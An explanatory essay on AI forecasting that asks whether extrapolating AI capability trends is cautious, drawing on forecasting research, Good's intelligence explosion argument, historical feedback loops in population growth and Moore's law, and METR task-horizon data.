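# Trend continuation and the intelligence explosion: is extrapolating AI progress a cautious forecast?

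## What it means to say that a trend will continue

Trend continuation is the assumption that a measured quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. Forecasters apply it to populations, sales and computer chips. Over the past few years they have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where several measures of capability have risen by a roughly constant percentage per month. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement makes the research faster, and years of progress happen in months or less.

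Whether extrapolating AI progress is cautious depends on which feature of the trend is assumed to continue and on what "cautious" means. People often treat trend continuation as the cautious forecast about AI and the intelligence explosion as the speculative one. Treating continuation as cautious works well enough for slow trends in quantities that don't affect their own growth. It is less reliable for AI, because the trends are steep and AI systems already do some of the work that produces them.

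### Level, growth rate and change in growth rate

A growing quantity has a level, which is its current size, and a growth rate, which is the percentage by which it rises each month or year. The growth rate may itself be rising or falling. A forecaster can assume that the level will stay the same, that the growth rate will stay the same, or that the growth rate will keep changing as it has been, and can honestly describe any of these forecasts as a continuation.

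Suppose a quantity stands at 1 today. A forecaster who holds the level fixed will predict that it still stands at 1 in three years. Four others agree that it will reach 2 in four months' time, and disagree only about what happens after that. Their forecasts, rounded, come out like this:

| What the forecaster assumes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level stays the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
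| It gains 1 every four months | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Each doubling takes 25% longer than the last | 6 | 17 | 39 |
| Each doubling takes four months | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |

A quantity that gains 1 every four months grows linearly. One that doubles every four months grows exponentially. Its doubling time is constant or, equivalently, it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, here about 19% a month. If successive doublings take 4, 5 and then 6.25 months, the quantity keeps growing but its growth rate falls. If they take 4, 3.6 and then 3.24 months, the growth rate rises, which is called super-exponential growth.

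In the last row, each doubling takes nine tenths as long as the one before, so even an endless run of doublings would take only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the quantity would reach infinity at month 40. Growth is called hyperbolic when its equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual view, which is that the equation might fit a real stretch of history well and then stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity. Exponential curves have the same limitation, since many turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as something runs short.

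Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If the last row is changed so that the speed of doubling rises by a tenth of its starting value each time, the doublings take 4 months, 3.64, 3.33, 3.08 and so on. These times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the quantity never becomes infinite, as it does at month 40 in the hyperbolic case. After three years it stands at about 15,000, compared with 512 under exponential growth and 3.8 million under hyperbolic growth. Yet the first few doubling times are within weeks of those in the hyperbolic case.

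It is hard to tell from a short record which row of the table applies. After one year the four growing forecasts range from 4 to 10, and a noisy measurement could easily fail to distinguish them. After three years the highest is about 380,000 times the lowest.

A forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate still has to choose which one. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports on the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has been doubling roughly every four months, according to the company, after earlier doubling every seven. Over three years, the older rate multiplies the starting length by about 35 and the newer one by 512, and a forecaster could also assume that the doubling time will keep shortening. The essay's own three examples, however,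 show growth slowing. A Claude model from March 2024 could complete four-minute tasks, one from a year later could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and one from a year after that could complete 12-hour tasks, so the length grew by a factor of about 22 and then by a factor of 8. Three rounded figures from one company's models can't overturn a longer series with more models in it, but they do show how much the estimated growth rate depends on the period chosen.

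### Three meanings of "conservative"

*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) defines a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. The article reviews decades of research on forecasting methods and condenses it into a single rule, "be conservative", with a checklist of 28 guidelines. Armstrong, Green and Graefe at first took the rule to mean that a forecaster who is uncertain should predict less change, which is close to the ordinary sense of a conservative estimate as a low one. They dropped this definition because it led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just made big cuts in its barriers to trade and investment, the evidence points to faster growth, and lowering the growth forecast would mean ignoring that evidence.

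By this definition, extrapolation is conservative only if nothing else the forecaster knows conflicts with it. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, in the version where computer performance doubles roughly every two years. It had held for half a century and they saw reason to think its causes would persist, so forecasting that it would weaken would not have been conservative without strong evidence of a change. They also say that scaling a trend down is not conservative when an important change in its causes is likely to push it up, such as a tax cut, the end of a tariff or a much improved product.

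Most trends that forecasters meet are less sturdy than Moore's law, and for those the research favours caution of a more familiar sort. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed what forecasters call the damped trend. The method starts by estimating the current level of a series and its current trend, meaning the amount it gains per period. An ordinary linear forecast adds the full trend again for every period ahead. The damped forecast adds less each time:

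forecast for *m* periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*) × trend

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software fits to the past data. With φ at 0.9, each period's gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, and the total gain can never exceed nine periods' worth of the original trend. The forecast bends towards a flat line. If the past trend was strong and steady, φ comes out near 1 and the damping almost vanishes. If the trend was erratic, φ comes out lower. (The row of the table in which each doubling takes 25% longer is a gentler relative of this. Its growth rate falls, but it has no ceiling.)

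Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, and economic and population figures. They fitted it to the earlier part of each series and compared its forecasts with the later part. One period ahead, its average error was 8.3%, close to the linear trend's 8.7%. Eighteen periods ahead, the gap was wider, at 21.7% against 24.8%. Linear forecasts tended to overshoot, and by more the further ahead they reached. An exponential trend corresponds to a φ above 1, which Gardner and McKenzie called "probably a dangerous option in an automatic forecasting model".

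Someone trained in this tradition would find the figure of 512 somewhat alarming, since even the forecast of 10 assumes an undamped trend. Thirty years later, in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) repeated a warning from Steven Schnaars, who had reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars advised readers to be most suspicious of forecasts that assume accelerating growth, because those had produced the largest errors.

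The same research does not support damping every trend, though. Among the yearly series that Gardner and McKenzie examined more closely, most had a strong trend, and the fitted method damped only about a fifth of them. They criticised a commercial system that damped every trend, because its long-range forecasts fell well below the data whenever the trend was strong. Gardner concedes in the later article that his own method may forecast too low for such series. An AI measure that has climbed steadily for years looks more like these strongly trending series than like monthly sales of spare parts. The tests also looked only six years ahead for yearly data and eighteen months ahead for monthly data. I put some weight on the general finding that forecasters overshoot, and much less on any particular amount of damping for AI.

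The specialists also disagree about how to handle short records, which are usual in AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest damping a trend towards zero when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record. Gardner thinks this is too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and rule changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.

 

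A forecast can stay close to the evidence and still predict dramatic change. In its essay, Anthropic supposes that Claude never acquires "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter and which results to trust, and argues that even then "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". The reading is conservative in that it starts from a premise sceptics hold, but compounding acceleration is not a mild outcome. The inference also skips a step. If each researcher can steer more work than before, research goes faster, but the acceleration compounds only if that gain keeps growing.

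Planners, by contrast, call a plan conservative when it leaves a margin against the worse mistake, and which mistake is worse depends on who is planning. Gardner developed the damped trend method while forecasting demand for spare parts for the US Navy, where a forecast that is too high leads to excess stock and one that is too low leaves customers waiting. Compared with the Navy's earlier method, his could cut the money tied up in stock by 7%, or $30 million. It could instead cut the average wait from 32 days to 26 with the same stock.

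Overestimating AI progress and underestimating it harm different people. A bank that lends against future demand for AI is prudent to assume slow growth. A government office that must be ready for dangerous capabilities is prudent to prepare for fast growth, even if it thinks slow growth more likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise urges policymakers to prepare for an explosion, while listing several things that might prevent one. In reply to Armstrong and colleagues, *The golden rule of forecasting: objections, refinements, and enhancements* (2015) raises the importance of highly improbable events. Another reply, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warns that the word "conservative" may mislead, and asks for more work on how far the guidelines apply to forecasts that give probabilities or ranges. Planners need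 such forecasts because a single best guess doesn't show how bad the bad case could be.

The forecast of 512 is close to the evidence if the quantity has doubled every four months for many years and nothing known threatens the causes of that growth. It is far from mild, and it is prudent for the government office but reckless for the bank. The forecast of 39 is milder, and the evidence may well favour it if the record is short and erratic. But an office that prepared for 39 and got 512 would have underestimated the quantity by a factor of 13.

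### Good's argument and the feedback loop

So far the quantity has grown for reasons outside itself, but in AI research, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better, which creates a feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), before any system could have put it into practice. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought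 it unlikely.

Three years later, Good (1965) stated the argument briefly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

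Ord points out that the argument relies on an unstated step, which is that the process repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Repetition alone does not determine the pace. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself. Capability follows the row of the table that ends at 39 if each design takes 25% longer than the last, and the row that ends at 3.8 million if each takes 10% less time. Good's premises are consistent with both, so his word "unquestionably" is too strong.

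Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input or step that nobody can speed up. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. With those inputs held fixed, growth slows down if the loop is weak, accelerates if it is strong, and stays exponential only if the loop has exactly the right strength.

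In the paper, "intelligence explosion" means only growth to infinity in finite time, though many people would use it for any very large speed-up. People use "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely. Two of the paper's authors list its competing uses in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, and some only to AI that improves itself with no human help.

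That last distinction, between AI that helps with research and AI that does all of it, matters a good deal. Suppose people still do a tenth of the work on each project and AI does the rest instantly. The project then takes a tenth as long as before. However much better the AI becomes at its part, the project cannot go faster unless the human part shrinks or speeds up. Anthropic expects a limit of this kind if AI writes code faster than people can review it. In mid-2026 the company still described choosing goals as human work, and said that Claude lagged well behind people at it.

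Once AI can do every step of AI R&D, humans no longer limit the pace of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which better and faster AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Other limits remain, because experiments need compute (the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas) and training needs data.

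AI will take over more and more research tasks during the long period between helping with research and doing all of it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress during this period. More capable AI can take on tasks that people used to do, and more efficient AI gets more research out of each unit of compute on tasks it has already taken on. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and faster progress of one kind cannot compensate for progress of the other kind that is too slow.

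### Three claims about steady growth

Disputes over extrapolating AI progress mostly turn on three claims, which people often run together.

One view is that steady growth is enough to produce an extreme outcome, even without a feedback loop. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years and about 262,000-fold in six. Anthropic reasons this way about the length of tasks AI can do. It says that if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within reach of AI in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. On this view, someone who predicts only that the existing trend will continue is already predicting an enormous change. Someone who disagrees can argue that growth will slow, or can accept the trend but deny that a large increase in the measure means an equally large change in the world.

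Another claim is that continued growth would strengthen the feedback loop, making a straight extrapolation too low. The past trend comes from years in which people did most of the research. If the trend continues, AI will be able to do more of that research, which changes the process that produced the trend. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate is then assuming that AI researchers will become ever more capable without affecting the speed of research. Such a forecast would not be conservative by the definition of Armstrong and colleagues, because a known cause is pushing the trend up. How much this matters depends on how strong the loop is and how much of its effect is already in the measured trend, since AI has been helping its developers for some time.

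The remaining claim, by contrast, is that steady growth has depended on rising inputs and may slow if those inputs stop rising, unless AI labour takes their place. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Progress in AI algorithms has historically depended on growing compute as well, and they list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as factors that could limit compute growth. A forecaster who projects a constant rate of progress therefore implicitly assumes that spending on these inputs will keep rising, or that AI researchers will substitute for the extra people and chips.

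These last two claims can both be true, in which case a single trend line combines two forces. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a simpler case, deaths on the roads. The number rises as people drive more miles and falls as cars and roads become safer, so it is hard to forecast from past totals alone. They advise forecasting the miles driven and the deaths per mile separately and multiplying the results. In a test on yearly series such as accidents, airline revenues and computer sales, this method cut forecast errors by 64% in the nine cases that met the researchers' conditions for using it. For AI, the corresponding parts would be the growth of people and compute and the contribution of AI to its own research. If AI's contribution rises about as fast as the growth of people and compute falls away, progress will look steady even though its causes are changing.

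## World population and Moore's law, two earlier trends with a feedback loop

Two long-running trends outside AI involved feedback loops of this general kind. World population growth accelerated for much of recorded history, but the acceleration ended within a few years of the paper that made it famous. Computer chips improved at a steady percentage rate for half a century, even though engineers used each generation of chips to design the next.

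### The 1960 forecast

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the time of Christ to 1958, and wanted an equation that fitted them.

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes more crowded, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the reverse for humans. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They let the percentage growth rate rise with some power of the population's size and used the data to estimate the power. It came out very close to 1, which means that a population twice as large grows about twice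 as fast in percentage terms. That is hyperbolic growth, and the fitted equation was:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bracket is the number of years left until mid-November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The stated margin of error is five and a half years either way, so the exact Friday was for show. Because the exponent is almost 1, halving the years left roughly doubles the population. Starting in 1960, with 67 years to go, the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 8.

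Here are the formula's values beside the actual population, in billions. The actual figures up to 2020 come from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, and the latest from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
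| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 (1 January) | about 8.3 |

The error in 2020 is enormous, but for a long time the formula looked good. It missed the historical estimates by only about 7% on average. The authors also worked out what earlier rulers could have predicted from the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne would have placed doomsday within 300 years of the right date, by their reckoning, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. ("Right" here means the date that the full data gave in 1960, so this is a test of consistency more than of accuracy.)

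For three decades after publication, the population ran ahead of the formula. In 1987 *Science* published a piece by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled, according to his website, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the population's fall below the formula to around 1993, and the formula and the counts do cross at about that time.

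Growth had begun to slow much earlier. The growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. For the formula to hold, the rate had to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth averaged about 1.9% a year in the 1970s, so it dropped below the required rate in the middle of that decade. The population itself did not fall behind the forecast until almost twenty years later, because it had started ahead. In 1987 it was still ahead of schedule, although growth had been too slow for more than a decade. Comparing only levels can therefore make a forecast look sound long after the trend has changed.

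### More people, more ideas, and then fewer births

Von Foerster and his colleagues explained their equation only loosely, in terms of cooperation. Kremer (1993) later gave an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it. Inventing the plough takes the same amount of work however many farmers will use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

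In the simplest version of the model, output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *p*^α

The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises whenever income per person is above a certain level and falls whenever it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the old income. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The final assumption is that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors:

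growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

Here *g* is the research productivity of each person. Putting the pieces together gives:

growth rate of *p* = *g* × *p* ÷ (1 − α)

So the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, almost exactly as in the 1960 fit. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. However, two series that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This gives some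 evidence that more people lead to more ideas.

The feedback loop can also keep growth accelerating despite substantial diminishing returns. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, its percentage contribution shrinks as technology improves. In Kremer's model, the population growth rate then rises with the two-thirds power of population instead of in direct proportion to it. Growth still accelerates because the number of inventors keeps rising, whereas with a fixed number of inventors, the growth rate of technology would fall.

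The acceleration ended because it eventually raised incomes enough to slow population growth. In the fuller version of his model, Kremer drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Population can grow only so fast, so as technology speeds up, income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, extra income speeds up population growth, but at high incomes it slows it. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including that people get more education and that, when wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children. Once income passes the turning point, population growth can decline while technology keeps improving, without any famine or environmental collapse.

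Kremer wrote thirty years after population growth peaked, and he generalised the model partly to fit the slowdown. The result is a plausible explanation of the slowdown, but explaining it afterwards was much easier than forecasting it would have been.

The demographers interviewed by Popular Science put more emphasis on falling death rates. Dean Spears of the University of Texas attributes the population boom mainly to better nutrition, sanitation and medicine, which kept more children alive. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. On his account, the drop in deaths was a single, limited gain that the 1960 paper wrongly treated as an endless acceleration.

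Checking births and deaths separately would have exposed the difficulty. The 1960 paper began with population growth as births minus deaths, then merged the two into a single growth rate. By 2020 its formula required growth of about 14% a year. Even if nobody died, that would take one birth a year for every seven people alive, counting men, children and the old. The advice of Armstrong and colleagues about road deaths applies here too: the parts should be forecast separately, because a total can hide the fact that one of them is close to its limit.

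Spears thinks there was never any good reason to expect such growth to continue, and some experts wrote to *Science* at the time to call the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, is kinder. He told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody in 1960 knew the peak was so near. Both can be correct, since it was possible to know that the acceleration had to stop without knowing when.

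Sixty years after the link began to fail, specialists can measure the fall in births very well but still disagree about its cause. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research explains in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the number of children per woman has dropped from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. In work excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say they think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation just replaces itself. They also find that births have fallen most outside the rich countries, and most among women with little money or schooling, and that none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern. The pattern is hard to reconcile with rising income as the main cause.

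The 1960 paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and its authors hoped it would not. They proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, and SciTechDaily reports that it has since fallen by slightly more than that. But they expected this to require a deliberate control mechanism. China and India later adopted coercive policies, though Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without them.

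### The same curve in economic output

Interest in hyperbolic growth survived the failure of the population forecast because a similar loop could run through the economy without more births, with output invested in machines and research that raise output further. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model allowed for random shocks, so it gave a range of possible futures, half of which reached infinite output by 2047. Roodman did not expect this to happen and took it as a sign that something outside the model would have to intervene.

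Ben Garfinkel objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the pre-modern data are too poor to establish hyperbolic growth. A few separate accelerations, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with fairly steady growth in between, might explain the record about as well. If growth has followed one smooth hyperbola, extrapolating it gives a date at which the curve goes to infinity, but if growth has jumped a few times for different reasons, the past jumps give little guidance on when another will come.

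Some of the early output figures are also largely derived from population data. Hanson (2000) describes how the economic historian Brad De Long filled a gap in his series for world product. De Long found a simple relation between population growth and output per person that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950, and he used it to infer output in earlier periods. The population estimates that Hanson and De Long used for premodern times came from much the same sources as Kremer's, so agreement between these studies is weaker confirmation than it appears.

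Kremer had a good reply to worries about random errors in the data. Such errors should hide the pattern he was looking for, because an estimate that is too low makes a population look small and its later growth look fast. He also considered whether the people who compiled the estimates had built their own theory into them. He judged that if they had, the theory was that population jumps after a major invention and then levels off, which was different from his own. But that theory is close to Garfinkel's alternative. When archaeologists and historians have to fill gaps with judgement, their estimates can do little to decide between a smooth curve and a series of jumps.

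Much of the simple model's close fit to Kremer's data comes from the periods after 1700. His table lists 50 million people and growth of 0.14% a year for 1000 BC, and 320 million people and growth of 0.12% for AD 1100. The population was more than six times larger but grew no faster, whereas the simple model predicts a growth rate about six times as high. Growth rates climbed strongly after 1700, to 0.45% in 1750 and 2% in 1960. Garfinkel's objection seems right on this evidence. Growth did accelerate over the whole span, but the hyperbola is one possible description of that acceleration, and the 2047 date is subject to all the uncertainty about which description is correct.

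### Chips that help to design chips

Moore's law, in the version that counts the transistors on a chip, has involved a feedback loop for decades. A modern chip is far too complicated to draw by hand, so engineers design and test it with software that runs on existing chips, and faster chips let them do more of this. The transistor count still doubled at roughly regular intervals, though one might have expected the doublings to come faster and faster if the loop alone had set the pace.

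In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so the figure measures total research effort, including equipment, rather than a head count.

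Economists call this diminishing returns to research. The industry got roughly the same percentage improvement each year from a much larger effort, so the improvement per researcher fell by nearly 7% a year. Each doubling needed just under 15% more research effort than the one before, which compounds to about 18-fold over twenty-one doublings.

The steady pace of Moore's law depended on exponential growth in research effort. Suppose the chip industry had kept that effort at its early-1970s level instead of adding people, and progress depended only on effort and on the difficulty of the next step. By a rough calculation, the first doubling would have taken two years, the next about 2.3, then 2.6 and so on. In a little over four decades, there would have been about ten doublings instead of twenty-one, making chips roughly a thousand times denser instead of two million times.

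The 18-fold figure also includes any help that better chips gave researchers. Researchers in the 2010s had far better design software than their predecessors, yet each contributed a much smaller percentage improvement. Without that help, output per researcher would have fallen even more. The trend therefore stayed steady even with the feedback loop, because the loop and the growing workforce together roughly offset the rising difficulty.

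Ord gives two reasons why extra research effort yields less than it used to. The first, fishing-out, is that researchers find the easier ideas first, leaving harder ones. The second, stepping-on-toes, is that people working at the same time duplicate one another's work or put more of their effort into coordination. Hiring fewer people may reduce duplication, but the easier ideas will already have been found.

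### Solomonoff's thought experiment

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, asked in 1985 what would happen if AI did all of the research on improving chips. In Ord's retelling, AI systems take over the work of keeping Moore's law going, and they run on the chips they are improving. When chip speeds double, the systems think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total never exceeds four years, and at the four-year mark the equation gives infinite speed.

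Solomonoff's version ignores the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found, but on the numbers above, including them makes surprisingly little difference. If each doubling needs just under 15% more work than the last, and the researchers doing it are twice as fast, it takes about 57% as long. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.15, 0.66 and so on, which adds up to about four years and eight months. The acceleration would disappear only if ideas became harder to find much faster, with each doubling needing at least twice the work of the last.

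The more serious problem is that a new chip needs more than research labour. Ord points out that Moore's law has also required growing amounts of capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips and physical limits to how good chips can get. Suppose the first doubling takes eighteen months of research and six months of factory work, and that the research time halves with each doubling while the factory time stays the same. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, about 8 and so on, settling towards six months each. Progress accelerates for a while and then becomes exponential again, about four times as fast as Moore's law. This is a simple example of Ord's general condition that growth to infinity requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero.

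The example also suggests why the historical loop was so much weaker than Solomonoff's. Faster chips sped up only the work that engineers had handed to software. People still chose the designs and solved the manufacturing problems, and they worked no faster than before.

### What carries over to AI

Population growth stopped accelerating when parents began having smaller families, and AI has no close counterpart to that change. Better farming produced more inventors only as long as parents kept having large families, whereas a company that makes its AI systems cheaper to run can use the savings to run more copies at once. In this respect, the link from better technology to more researchers should be more dependable in AI than it was in human history.

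Other links in the loop could still fail, and a curve fitted to total progress would give little warning. The 1960 formula drew on two thousand years of population estimates and then held for another thirty years, while most AI trends cover only a few years. If chip supply starts to grow more slowly, or experiments begin to take up most of the time in each round of research, an accelerating curve could fit well until the constraint starts to slow progress. Tracking the inputs and the growth rate separately is therefore better than waiting for total progress to fall below the forecast.

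People often cite Moore's law to show that an exponential trend can outlast repeated predictions of its end, as it did for decades. But sustaining it took an 18-fold increase in research effort, so the precedent supports an AI trend only while effort rises comparably. If AI labour supplies that increase, Solomonoff's arithmetic shows that growth could become faster than exponential. How much faster depends on the share of the work that is still limited by factories, experiments or people. That share can't be estimated from the history of either world population or Moore's law, because humans did nearly all of the research in both.

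## The length of tasks that AI can do, extrapolated

The most commonly extrapolated AI trend is the growth of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. If the trend continues to mid-2028, the horizon will be either about a month or more than four years, depending on which years are used to estimate the growth rate.

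### From timed tasks to a success curve

METR begins by timing people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how people with relevant expertise worked through two existing collections of software and AI research problems, along with 66 new, shorter tasks. The full set runs from tasks of one second to tasks of 16 hours. AI agents, meaning models connected to tools that let them run code, then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

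The time a task takes people turns out to predict well whether a model will succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. METR therefore fits a falling curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *s* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

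OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how gradually the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original task set, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that the forum user tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply that *s* is about 0.8, so the model should complete about 13% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon and fail about 13% of those a tenth as long. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore still fail tasks that take people less than two hours. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner.

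The best models' horizons have risen like this:

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

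The GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), and the Mythos figure comes from METR via Anthropic. The rest come from METR (2026), which enlarged its task set that January and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than half in this update, although the model had not changed. METR found that most of its new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide.

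The last figure in the series is a lower bound ("at least") because the enlarged set still has few tasks long enough to test the best models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on that set. On 20 November 2026, it published results from a much harder one. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

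### Four ways to continue the same trend

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR later corrected its analysis, cutting recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the 89 days slightly. Other recent estimates are around four months. Anthropic uses that figure, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success.

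Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026, makes a convenient starting point. June 2028 is 28 months later. Counting about 167 hours of work to a month, the rates give:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 28 months | Horizon in June 2028 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 | 190 hours | just over a month |
| 131 days | 6.5 | 1,100 hours | six and a half months |
| 4 months | 7 | 1,500 hours | nine months |
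| 89 days | 9.6 | 9,100 hours | four and a half years |

Every row continues the trend, with no acceleration and no damping, yet the highest result is almost 50 times the lowest.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate, which becomes 640 to 8,400 hours by June 2028 if the length doubles every four months. That roughly thirteenfold range is wider than the eightfold difference between using a four-month and a seven-month doubling time. Over a long enough forecast, the doubling time would matter more, because an error in the rate compounds while an error in the starting point stays the same multiple.

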